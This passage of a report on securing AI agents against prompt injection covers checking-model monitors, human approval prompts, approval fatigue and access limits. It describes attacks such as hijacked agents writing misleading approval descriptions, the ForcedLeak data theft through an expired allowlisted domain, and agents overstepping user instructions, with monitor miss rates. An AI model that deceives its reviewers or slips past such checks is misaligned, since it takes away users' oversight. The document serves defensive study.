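| GPT-4o mini | ActGuard | 48.3% | 47.5% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 5.0% | 7.7% | 14.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | ActGuard | 26.7% | 26.1% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | None | 70.0% | 67.7% | 5.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | ActGuard | 60.0% | 57.5% | 0% |

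These results are much better than those in *AgentDyn* for detectors and for programs written in advance. But ActGuard also raised Gemini's utility fivefold when nobody was attacking, which a defence shouldn't do. ActGuard's prompt includes an instruction to keep using tools until the task is finished, which may explain part of the gain. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the newest of the three models, resisted most of the attacks without ActGuard, and its task completion rate fell by 10 percentage points with it.

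On the benchmark's everyday tasks, the check on arguments reduced the attack success rate from 24.5 percent to 3.0 percent. However, tracing an account number to its source doesn't establish that it is correct. The checking model is instructed not to treat a payment detail as an injection if it belongs to a bill the user asked to pay. The agent couldn't pay bills without this exception, but an invoice that simply contains a false account number would probably pass the check.

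Wang and colleagues tried two attacks tailored to ActGuard, and neither succeeded more often than the ordinary ones. They didn't run an automated search like the one used against AttriGuard or compare the two systems directly, so ActGuard's 2.1 percent and AttriGuard's 7 percent aren't comparable. ActGuard roughly doubled the time per task with DeepSeek V4 Flash, from 54 to 106 seconds.

### The User Alignment Critic in Chrome

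Google uses a checking model in Chrome, where Gemini can browse on a user's behalf. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, that examines each action after the planner proposes it.

The critic, which Google also built with Gemini, receives only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content. It compares the action with the user's stated goal and can approve or veto it. After a veto, it sends feedback to the planner, which tries again and can return control to the user if it keeps failing. A variant of the critic helps decide which new sites the agent may visit.

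Parker concedes that the critic has less context than the planner but considers its job simpler. How much the critic can catch depends on what the metadata contains. In one of the attacks by Choi and colleagues, an agent summarizing reviews meant to click "Read More" and clicked "Buy Now" instead. The critic can easily see that a purchase isn't part of summarizing reviews if the metadata gives the button's real label, but the click looks harmless if the metadata repeats the planner's description.

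Google has published no error rates for the critic. Berschadski (2026) describes the same design eight months later in *Future Mode Part 2* and claims that the critic instantly vetoes an attempt to hijack the agent, but gives no supporting figures.

### Auto mode in Claude Code

Anthropic has published much more about the checking model in Claude Code, its coding agent. Claude Code used to ask the user before it ran a command or changed a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes a mode in which a classifier takes over most of these decisions. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans in August 2026.

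Many actions never reach the classifier. Software lets the agent read and search files, and edit files in the current project, where the user can review and undo the changes. The classifier checks the rest, including shell commands, web requests and calls to external tools.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes tool results, which is where injections arrive, and the agent's explanations of its actions, so that they can't influence the classifier to allow a bad action. If the agent tries to follow an instruction in a file to post secret keys to a website, the classifier can block the action without reading the file, because nothing the user said authorizes it. The classifier performed worse when Anthropic also gave it the removed text. When it received only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user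 had clearly requested.

The classifier compares each action with what the user has authorized and with more than twenty default rules, which cover actions such as irreversible deletion and sending internal data outside. Users can add rules and specify which services they trust. The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is biased towards blocking. The second runs only if the first flags the action, and it reasons through the case before making the final decision.

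Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real oversteps missed | Synthetic data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets through about three times as many dangerous actions. The 17 percent comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. In those cases, the agent was trying to help and went too far, rather than acting on a stranger's instructions. The synthetic data-theft tests are probably closer to what an attacker would attempt.

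In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but overestimated what the user had agreed to. A user who says "Clean up the PR", for example, hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. If the agent cancels a job the user never named, the classifier's restricted view also prevents it from determining whether the agent looked the name up or invented it.

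When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the software hands control to the user, or ends the session if no user is available. The classifier also checks any task the agent delegates to another agent. This is the last point at which it can distinguish the first agent's instructions from a user's request, because the two look the same to the second agent.

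Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that later changes gave the classifier more facts from sources that software can check, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. This eases the trade-off by giving the classifier context without showing it a stranger's text. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and the share the classifier missed fell from 12 to 7 percent after the changes. Part of the improvement was on attacks Anthropic had never seen.

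Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. However, only 0.09 percent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the safeguards off, so the classifier had almost nothing to catch. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative about the value of automatic review in general. Attacks succeeded 19.0 percent of the time when the model had full access and 5.8 percent in Auto-review, the corresponding mode in OpenAI's Codex. The attacks were originally optimized against an older Claude model, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

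Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### When the agent and the checker fail together

Suppose, as an illustration, that 10,000 injections reach an agent and it proposes the attacker's action in 2 percent of cases, or 200. If a checking model misses 10 percent of those, 20 attacks succeed, which is 0.2 percent of the total. It is tempting to get the same figure by multiplying two published miss rates, 0.02 × 0.1. This works only if the failures are independent, meaning that the checking model is no more likely to miss an attack that fooled the agent than any other. In general,

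P(both fail) = P(agent fails) × P(checker fails | agent fails)

If the attacks that fool the agent are also the hardest to catch, the checking model might miss half of the 200. Then 100 attacks succeed, five times as many as the multiplication predicts.

Models with similar training may well share weaknesses. Chrome's critic and planner are both Gemini models, and in March auto mode's classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and checked agents that also ran on Claude models. Neither Google nor Anthropic has published how often the checking model and the model it checks fail on the same attack. Using another company's model as the checker may not solve this, because many of the attacks that worked on Claude Opus 4.5 in the Gray Swan competition also worked on other developers' models.

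Giving the classifier different inputs from the agent's probably makes it more independent than using a different model would. A web page's wording can't mislead a classifier that never receives the page, even if the classifier is the same model as the agent. But both receive the user's messages, and both may, for the same reason, interpret "Clean up the PR" as permitting more than the user intended.

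ActGuard includes a small test of using the same model as both the agent and the checker. When GPT-4o mini did both jobs, attacks succeeded 1.6 percent of the time, compared with 2.1 to 2.5 percent when three other models did the checking. Sharing a model therefore didn't let more attacks through, but this was partly because GPT-4o mini flagged too much. About 31 percent of the passages it flagged were harmless, compared with 12.5 percent for GPT-5 mini, and the agent completed half as many tasks under attack.

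Another of Anthropic's studies allows a direct calculation, although it pairs the classifier with people. Each of 1,053 paid testers saw one dangerous command among the usual permission requests, and the classifier judged the same commands. The testers missed 910 and the classifier missed 116. If the failures were independent, both would have missed about

116 × 910 / 1,053 ≈ 100

Anthropic's counts imply that 110 commands got past both the testers and the classifier. The testers caught 15 percent of the commands that the classifier caught, but only 5 percent of those it missed, so the same commands seem to have been hard for both. Multiplying the two miss rates, which assumes that the misses are independent, predicts a total close to 110 only because the testers missed most commands whether or not the classifier caught them. If a more careful reviewer tended to miss the same commands as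 the classifier, that prediction would be much further off.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Most of an agent's actions are harmless, so even a small rate of false alarms produces many of them. As an illustration, suppose that an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are malicious. A checking model catches 90 percent of malicious actions and wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless ones. It raises

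- 10 × 0.90 = 9 real alarms, and
- 9,990 × 0.02 ≈ 200 false ones.

Only 9 of about 209 alarms are real, or roughly 4 percent. Catching the tenth attack would barely change that share, while reducing false alarms would have a larger effect. At the 0.4 percent false alarm rate that Anthropic measured for both stages of its classifier, there would be about 40 false alarms, and 18 percent of all alarms would be real.

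The effect of a false alarm depends on what the software does next. If it asks a person each time, that person sees about 22 harmless actions for each malicious one, which encourages approval fatigue. If it abandons the task instead, long tasks are the least likely to finish. In a task with 50 harmless actions, a 2 percent false-alarm rate gives a 64 percent chance of at least one wrongful block, if errors are independent. At 0.4 percent, the chance is 18 percent. If the software sends the action back to the agent, a false alarm only causes a retry, but a real one gives a hijacked agent another attempt. Auto mode limits these attempts by having a person take over after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

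## Human approval before consequential actions

Many agents stop before a consequential action and ask a person. An approval is that person's decision to let a particular proposed action run. Suppose the schedule assistant has read the attacker's calendar entry and tries to send the password-reset emails to an outside address. With an approval step, the following happens:

1. The agent proposes the call, with the attacker's address as the recipient.
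2. The software holds the call, because a policy requires approval for sending email. In the design that *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes, it also saves the exact call with all its arguments.
3. The software shows the user a description of the call.
4. The user approves or refuses.
5. After an approval, the software runs the saved call. After a refusal, it tells the agent why, and the agent can pass this on or try something else.

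The agent can work on other parts of the task during step 4. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey, found approval steps in 15 commercial systems. Most request approval for one command or call at a time. Codex requests it only for actions that would reach outside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer. Some systems also let the person edit the call before approving it, or attach comments to a plan.

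A user who asked an agent for a schedule has a good chance of noticing a request to approve sending password resets to a stranger. But the request has to appear at the right moment and show what the tool call will actually do, and the user has to still be reading approval prompts by then.

### When to ask

Asking before every action would take up much of the time the agent saves. As a rough rule, the software should ask if

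p × L × c > k

Here p is the probability that the action is harmful, L is the loss if it is, c is the chance that the user catches it, and k is the cost of the interruption. Suppose a payment has a 0.1 percent chance of being harmful, the loss would be $5,000, and the user would catch 60 percent of bad payments. Asking is worth 0.001 × $5,000 × 0.6 = $3. If the interruption costs $0.50 of the user's time, the software should ask. If the loss would be only $50, asking is worth 3 cents and the software should let the payment through. With the other figures unchanged, the break-even loss is about $833.

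Whether an approval prompt is worthwhile depends as much on the user's attention as on the danger. If the user catches only 5 percent of bad payments, asking about the $5,000 payment is worth $0.25, less than the $0.50 cost of the interruption. Attention also depends on how often the software asks. A prompt about a $50 payment costs more than $0.50 if it makes the user less careful with the next prompt, which may be about $5,000.

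The rule leaves out wrongful refusals. If a user refuses one harmless request in ten and each refusal wastes $5 of work, this adds about $0.50 to the average cost of an approval prompt, doubling it. The probability p is also hard to estimate, because it depends on whether anyone has attacked this particular agent. Labels like those in FIDES can help by showing whether the planner chose a payment before or after reading untrusted content. A payment chosen before is much less likely to come from an attacker, so the software could require approval only for payments chosen afterwards.

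### Checking a long task partway through

In *When Should Users Check?*, presented at the human-computer interaction conference CHI 2026, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) study the timing of checks when the danger is the agent's own mistakes. They first watched eight people use three commercial agents for tasks such as planning a trip and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. When the result was wrong, they typically went back through the steps from the beginning to find the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while the agent redid every later step.

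Zhou and colleagues turned this into a model that chooses the checkpoints with the lowest expected time. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i and will next check at step j. The expected time to finish is

T(i, j) = confirm + P(no error) × T(j) + Σₘ P(first error at m) × [diagnose + correct + redo + T(m − 1)]

T(j) is the shortest expected time to finish from a verified step j. The sum covers every step m where the first error could be. It includes T(m − 1) because a user who finds the first error at m knows that every earlier step is correct. A longer gap between checks requires fewer confirmations but leaves more steps to search and redo. An algorithm works backwards from the last step to find the best checkpoints. In one five-step example where the first two steps are the least reliable, a user who has verified step 1 should check after steps 2 and 3, and then only after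 step 5.

The researchers tested the model on 48 people from a university community. Each person supervised simulated agents shopping online, editing images and playing the cooking game Overcooked, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end. The simulation reproduced errors that real agents had made, such as failing to replace an out-of-stock item.

With checkpoints, the average task took 229 seconds instead of 265, or 13.5 percent less, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. Most of the gain came from tasks with early errors, which took about 29 percent less time. Tasks with errors in the middle took about 2 percent less, and those with late errors took 4.5 percent more. Each confirmation was also 38 percent quicker because participants had fewer steps to think about.

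The saving is probably smaller in practice because every trial in the comparison contained an error. At the accuracy rates the researchers assumed, about a third of runs would have no errors, and a checkpoint would only add time to those runs. More reliable agents would make error-free runs even more common.

The study also treats every error as reversible. An agent can replace an item in a shopping cart, but it can't take back an email with password resets. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checkpoints before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. The software has to ask for approval before such an action, because a check two steps later would come too late. An attacker's action may also be harder to spot than the errors in the study, which nobody had tried to hide.

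### Descriptions an attacker can write

In many coding agents, the agent writes the description that the user approves, so an attacker who has taken over the agent through an injection also influences that description. The security company Checkmarx publicized this problem in 2025 under the name "Lies-in-the-Loop". A hijacked agent can give a harmless summary of a harmful command, or surround the dangerous part with so much ordinary text that the user never sees it. It can also get approval for one action and then run another. The vendors that Checkmarx notified considered the problem outside the threats their products were meant to resist.

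Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, put the difference between a bad and a good description in two formulas. Today's prompts compute the description σ from a label on the web page, ℓ, and text from the model, m:

σ = f(ℓ, m)

The attacker may control both. A trustworthy prompt would instead compute it from the true details of the action, θ(a), and the user's original instruction, I:

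σ = g(θ(a), I)

Banks faced the same problem with hijacked computers. Since September 2019, European Union rules have required banks to show a customer the amount and the payee of most online payments. The code that authenticates the payment becomes invalid if either changes, so malicious software on the customer's computer can't obtain a code for a $50 payment to a shop and use it to send $5,000 to a thief. If the bank displays the details on a separate device, the software can't disguise the payee either, though the customer still has to read the screen. Hardware wallets, small devices that store the keys to cryptocurrency, similarly show each transaction on their own display.

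### What You Approve Is What Executes

Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, applies this idea to coding agents and calls the goal "consent integrity". It has four conditions:

- Trusted software produces the description from the actual command, and not from the agent's account of it.
- The description includes every fact that matters for security, such as where the command sends data or whether it destroys something.
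- The agent can't alter the display or answer the prompt itself.
- The approval covers only the command that the user saw. The software computes a short code (a hash) from the command, and refuses to run any command with a different code.

Commands are harder to display clearly than payments. Anyone can understand an amount and a payee, but they may not understand a line of code, and attackers can disguise it. Weng's prototype decodes disguised commands, reads any scripts they would run, and reports the effect in plain words, for instance that a command would run code from the internet. If the prototype can't determine the effect, it marks the command "uninspectable" and still asks the user. A list of trusted tools lets some commands run without an approval prompt.

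Weng tested the prototype on two collections of commands, without human participants. Of 1,330 known ways to abuse ordinary programs, the prototype flagged 90 percent and let the rest pass silently, all of which used tools on its trusted list. It would also have asked for approval in 95.9 percent of 28,798 examples of normal use. It refused all three attempts to swap a command after approval, which shows only that the comparison of codes works as intended.

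The prototype prompted the user for 90 percent of the abusive commands but also for 95.9 percent of the normal ones, so a prompt alone doesn't indicate abuse. It named a specific danger for only 30 percent of the abusive commands and marked 60 percent "uninspectable", compared with 87 percent of the normal ones. A user who sees "uninspectable" therefore learns almost nothing about whether to refuse. The second collection probably exaggerates the number of prompts, since it covers 6,503 tools and most people use far fewer. Weng acknowledges that a longer trusted list means fewer prompts but more abuses that run without one. Weng also assumes that the agent can't bypass the prototype or tamper with its display, but didn't build the parts that would ensure this.

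### The Verifiable Action Card

Irshad and colleagues built a more complete system for agents that use web browsers, where the details of an action are easier to read. It works as follows:

1. The software marks everything from the web page as untrusted, and keeps it separate from the user's instruction.
2. When the agent is about to submit something, such as a payment form, the software reads the real destination, recipient, amount and any attached file from the form. It ignores the label on the button.
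3. It compares these details with the user's instruction. If the user never mentioned the recipient or the amount, or asked only for information, it marks the action as higher risk.
4. It displays the details on a card in the browser's own interface, which the web page can't change. The most prominent button is "Deny".
5. After an approval, it checks the recipient and amount once more as the request leaves the browser. If either has changed, it stops the action and asks again.

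In one of the paper's examples, the user asks to save a bank transfer as a draft, but the button labelled "Save draft" actually sends the money. An ordinary approval prompt repeats the label, so the user has no reason to refuse. The approval card instead shows a transfer, the amount and a recipient the user has never heard of.

Irshad and colleagues tested the card on 24 scenarios with several models. Attacks succeeded 68 to 100 percent of the time without the card, depending on the model, and never with it. The agents completed 78 percent of the legitimate tasks, and the card caused no wrongful refusals.

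No people took part in this test either. A program played the user and refused whenever the card contained a reason to. The result shows that the card displayed enough information for a perfectly attentive user, but the test did not measure how many real users would read it.

Accurate details also don't help a user who can't judge them. People who ask an agent to pay a bill rarely mention the account number, so the card would presumably mark an ordinary bill as higher risk, just as it would one with a false account number.

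### What an approval covers

Even an honest description can be out of date when the action runs. Suppose the user approves an email to a mailing list, and someone joins the list before the software sends it. The tool call hasn't changed, but the email now reaches a person the user didn't have in mind. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls this "stale consent" and argues that people should approve an effect, such as the actual list of recipients. Its system, EffectGuard, dry-runs risky actions.

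*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) makes each approval valid for one use, starting from one particular state of the data. For a request to cancel the unshipped items in an order, the approval specifies which items may change, their new status, and the refund, and it requires the shipped items to stay as they are. An agent couldn't use the same approval to issue a second refund.

Commercial products often ask for broader approval than the immediate action requires. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Codex needs permission to replace a word in one file. Codex shows the user a long line of code and offers to allow the same editing command in future without asking. A user who accepts has approved far more than the one change. The offer is popular because narrow approvals mean more prompts.

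### A harmless step in a harmful sequence

A user who approves one exact call can still miss harm that took several steps to prepare. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only the totals. An injection in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the individual invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all what the user would expect, so an approval prompt that shows the exact call gives no reason to refuse.

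The system tracks which data went into each file, much as FIDES does with labels, but shows the result to a person. The approval prompt repeats the user's restriction word for word and shows the exact file and recipient. It then describes the combined effect in one statement. In this example, the statement is that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would send it to the auditor. The user can open the recorded events behind that statement. The prompt doesn't label the action a violation, so the user has to decide whether it is one.

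Hossain and colleagues tested this on people. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave 20 of them each of four prompts. Everyone made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests:

| What the prompt contains | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
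| The user's restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organizing that information may have helped further, but the study was too small to be sure. The last prompt reduced harmful approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, after adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, with a 95 percent interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, each of the two prompts led to 7 harmful approvals out of 30.

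The better prompts took 17 seconds longer to read, which is easily worthwhile when the stakes are high. They raised the share of harmful requests that people caught from 45 to 76 percent. For the $5,000 payment with a 0.1 percent chance of harm, that improvement saves an average of about $1.54 per prompt. For the $50 payment, it saves about a cent and a half.

Those percentages are probably too optimistic for everyday use. Half the requests in the study were harmful, so the volunteers had good reason to be suspicious, and they had only 12 decisions to make.

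Hossain and colleagues also tested the tracking software without people, using agents built on two small open models. With a stand-in user that approved everything, the agents carried out a forbidden action in 52 and 58 of 120 attacks. When the software blocked whatever it found to be a violation or couldn't assess, these numbers fell to 6 and 7, but each agent also completed 4 fewer of 120 harmless tasks. The software can therefore stop most clear violations by itself. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending the uncertain cases to people, with a note of what evidence is missing.

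### Approval fatigue

Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" for what Costa and colleagues call "confirmation fatigue". In August 2026 Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code accept 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval.

Most commands are harmless, so even a careful reviewer would accept most of them, and the 97 percent acceptance rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Comparing it with the rate for plans doesn't show whether they are, because people may reject a plan when they prefer a different approach, while a command that reads a file gives them little to disagree with.

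Users' settings are stronger evidence that people want to avoid approval prompts. As of June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules are broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts.

In the study where Anthropic's paid testers missed 910 of 1,053 dangerous commands, the share they caught fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The testers knew they were being evaluated but didn't know what for.

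Under the rule for when to ask, these figures make a prompt about the $5,000 payment worth $0.85 early in a session and $0.25 later. If an interruption costs $0.50, the prompts that came before have made this one no longer worthwhile. The payment is still as dangerous as before, so it makes sense to drop the less important prompts instead.

But fatigue within a session can't explain most of the failures, because the testers caught only about 17 percent of the dangerous commands even near the beginning. They may have brought the habit of clicking "approve" from their own work, or found the commands hard to interpret. They also had little to lose, since they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic used the study to justify replacing manual approval with auto mode as the default, so an independent replication would be valuable. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, people shown the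 most basic prompt caught 45 percent of harmful requests. The two studies differ in many ways, but the gap is what one would expect if people look harder when harmful requests are common.

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that misused files. The reports cover 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses that hadn't yet caused any known harm. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of the 290. In 80 of those, actions went ahead on automatic approval, often because the user had turned on "YOLO mode". In 31, the approval prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide. The two counts add up to 111, so at least six reports involved both.

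In the 80 cases of automatic approval, users had switched the prompts off, which Zhong and colleagues attribute to the hundreds of prompts a single session can produce. The 31 other cases have a different cause. A prompt to run a setup script, for example, looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever the script contains. A better description would have helped with that, but reducing the number of prompts would not.

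The reports can't show how well approval works overall, because people rarely write about the times an approval prompt prevented a disaster. Most of the reports concern an agent's own mistakes, and prompt injection was a cause in only 21.

Zhong and colleagues propose replacing most prompts with one review at the end. Their system, YoloFS, holds back every change an agent makes to the computer's files until the user accepts it. The agent sees the effects of each command and can undo them. YoloFS interrupts only for actions nobody can undo, such as reading a secret key. In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8, and in the other 3 the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS needed fewer interactions than the usual prompts, and the agents succeeded just as often.

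This seems a good arrangement for files, but it can't hold back an email or a payment in the same way, because those take effect outside the computer. Zhou and colleagues also found that participants who checked only at the end said they felt lost, because they had to go through all the steps at once without knowing which one was wrong.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestions without checking them properly. Approval fatigue builds up over many approval requests, but automation bias can affect even the first one, because it comes from trust in the system. It may get worse as agents improve, since a person who has seen an agent be right a hundred times has less reason to check the next request, even though an injection could have caused it.

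In the first study by Zhou and colleagues, participants missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. In three of these, they had noticed an unexpected result but assumed the agent would correct itself later. Hossain and colleagues cite two other studies from 2026 with similar findings. Madeleine Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that an interface that helped people find errors in an agent's records faster also gave them false confidence. Xinfeng Li and colleagues found that people rarely notice when someone uses a compromised agent to deceive them.

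An explanation from the agent can make this worse because it gives the person a reason to agree and may rest on the same false information that misled the agent. This happened when coding agents asked for approval on the basis of forged data. Hossain and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations made people rely too much on a system unless the explanations also made its conclusions easier to check. Their prompt therefore links each statement to the recorded events.

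A summary from trusted software carries a similar risk. In the test without people, the tracking software missed 7 of 120 violations. A person who has learned to rely on its statements might approve those violations more readily than they would without a summary. Hossain and colleagues didn't measure this, because the summaries in their user study were all correct. They propose a further study in which some summaries are deliberately wrong, to find out how often people notice.

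## Limiting the agent's access and combining the safeguards

A checking model can miss an attack, and a user can approve one without reading it. The damage then depends on what the agent can access. If the schedule assistant can't read old emails, the attacker can't obtain the password resets, even if every other safeguard fails.

### Credentials, sandboxes and separate sessions

A credential is a password, key or token that lets software use an account. An assistant with full access to the user's email account can search, send and delete messages, whatever its task is. A narrower credential might let it read today's calendar and send email but not search the mailbox. If the credential also expires after ten minutes, a thief who copies it has little time to use it.

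General-purpose agents are harder to restrict because nobody knows in advance what users will ask for. An article published by O'Reilly gives the example of a coding agent that summarizes a file, writes code, runs it and queries company data in one session. The article recommends that such an agent hold no powerful credential by default and instead request one for each action, with ordinary software granting or refusing the request. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions anyone has authorized there.

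Developers use a sandbox to limit what the agent's code can do once it runs, which credentials don't control. The sandbox gives the code only the files it needs and few or no network connections. An injected command can still ruin the files inside the sandbox, but not the rest of the computer. However, Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports a warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that agents may find weaknesses in the sandbox and escape.

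An injection stays in the context until the session ends, so it also helps to give each task its own session. If the assistant summarizes a stranger's newsletter in one session and prepares the schedule in another, instructions in the newsletter don't reach the session that can send email unless saved notes or a summary carry them over. Without such notes and summaries, though, the user has to repeat information from earlier sessions.

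### Which sites Chrome's agent may use

Browsers normally stop a page on one site from reading the user's data on another. An agent that reads and clicks for the user can bypass this protection. For example, text on a recipe site might make the agent open the user's bank site, where the user is already logged in.

Parker describes how Google limits an agent's access in Chrome with "Agent Origin Sets" (an origin is roughly a website). For each task, a gating function selects the relevant sites and sorts them into two lists: sites the agent can only read, and sites where it can also click and type. If the user wants to buy the ingredients for a recipe, the recipe site might be read-only and the supermarket's site writable, while the bank's site would be on neither list. Chrome doesn't show the agent content from unlisted sites, including their advertisements on listed pages.

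The gating function receives no web content, so the recipe page can't make it add the bank. A separate fixed rule limits the web addresses the model writes itself to known, public ones, because a made-up address can contain stolen data. Chrome also asks for the user's permission before the agent opens a site on a list of sensitive ones, such as banks, or signs in with a saved password. The model has no access to the password.

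An attacker can still do harm within the listed sites. For example, a review on the supermarket's site could lead the agent to buy the wrong product. The first version, from December 2025, was simpler than the design and tracked only the writable list. In August 2026, Berschadski described the agent as confined to sites strictly relevant to the task, but he didn't mention whether Google had added the second list. He also explained that in companies the agent inherits the employee's access limits. An injection can still misuse the authority the employee has, as in any confused-deputy attack.

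### Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode is a blunter restriction for ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it in February for companies, schools and healthcare organizations, and OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts in June.

Lockdown Mode mainly closes the routes by which data can leave. ChatGPT can browse only copies of web pages that OpenAI has already stored, so no request reaches an attacker's server. The mode also limits or turns off images in answers, Deep Research, Agent Mode, file downloads and live connections to other services. These restrictions cover the routes that EchoLeak and ShadowLeak used.

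The model can still read an injection in a stored page and give a false answer. The user also loses most of ChatGPT's ability to act as an agent. OpenAI recommends the mode for a small group, such as executives and security teams, and considers it unnecessary for most people. Companies that depend on connected apps can choose which apps, and which actions within them, remain available, but each one they keep could again give data a way to leak out.

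OpenAI lets developers turn on internet access for Codex and restrict it to a list of domains. The settings page has an "Elevated Risk" label.

### A trusted domain for five dollars

An allowlist is a list of permitted destinations, with everything else blocked. In September 2025 the security company Noma disclosed an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce that got past one. The attack, called ForcedLeak, received a severity score of 9.4 out of 10. Based on the accounts by O'Reilly and The Hacker News' *Salesforce Patches Critical ForcedLeak* (2025), it worked like this:

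1. The attacker fills in a form for potential customers on a company's website and puts instructions in the description field. The form's contents go into the company's customer database.
2. Later, an employee asks the agent to deal with that entry.
3. The agent does so, but also follows the hidden instructions and looks up sensitive customer data.
4. The data leaves in a request for an image on an outside domain.

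Salesforce's software should have blocked the last step, because it allowed connections only to approved domains. But Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, reports that my-salesforce-cms.com was still on the approved list after its registration had expired. Noma's researchers bought the domain for about five dollars. The software checked only the domain's name, so it allowed connections to the researchers' server.

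Salesforce has since recovered the domain and now stops its agents from sending output to untrusted addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*. These changes fix this case, but any allowlist needs someone to remove old entries and watch for changes of ownership. This upkeep wouldn't have stopped EchoLeak, which went through a domain that Microsoft still owned. A file-sharing site poses a similar problem because the attacker can open an account there too.

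### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, offers a simple test for how much access is too much. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
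- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

"Change state" covers actions such as deleting a file or making a payment. The rule therefore extends the lethal trifecta, which concerns only data theft. An agent that needs all three properties must have supervision, through human approval or another reliable check.

Meta applies the rule to an email assistant that could receive an injection in spam. With B and C, the assistant reads only emails from trusted senders. With A and C, it reads everything but has no real private data, for instance because it runs in a test environment. With A and B, it can read the whole mailbox but send email only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

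An agent can sometimes change its combination partway through a session. It could start by researching on the web with A and C, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. An injection from the web would still be in the context but couldn't make the agent send out what it found in those systems. Meta mentions only disabling communication, but under its definition of C the agent would also have to lose the ability to change anything in those systems.

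Evoke Security (2025) objects that the rule limits agents too much, and that requiring approval shifts the burden to users, who often fail at it. In Anthropic's study, paid testers missed most of the dangerous commands, which supports the second objection. It can also be difficult to decide whether an agent has one of the rule's properties. For example, an assistant that reads email only from trusted senders would still read a stranger's text if a trusted colleague forwarded it.

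The rule's diagram makes it look stronger than it is. According to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), the diagram labels every combination of two properties "Safe", but an assistant with only A and B can still give its user a false answer, and the user may act on it. In the text, Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't prevent harms such as misinformation and the agent's own mistakes, and warns that a user may confirm an action blindly. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and says it is hard to apply to background agents, which have nobody to ask.

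The rule is most useful early in a design, when a developer can still easily remove a property. It does not measure how much of each property an agent has, so access to one calendar and access to ten years of email both count as B.

### A simulation of combined safeguards

Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, compared policies, human approval and taint tracking, separately and together. They wrote 13 tasks for an agent with 12 tools, some of which change the settings of industrial equipment. In most tests, they simulated the model using assumed probabilities that it would obey an injection.

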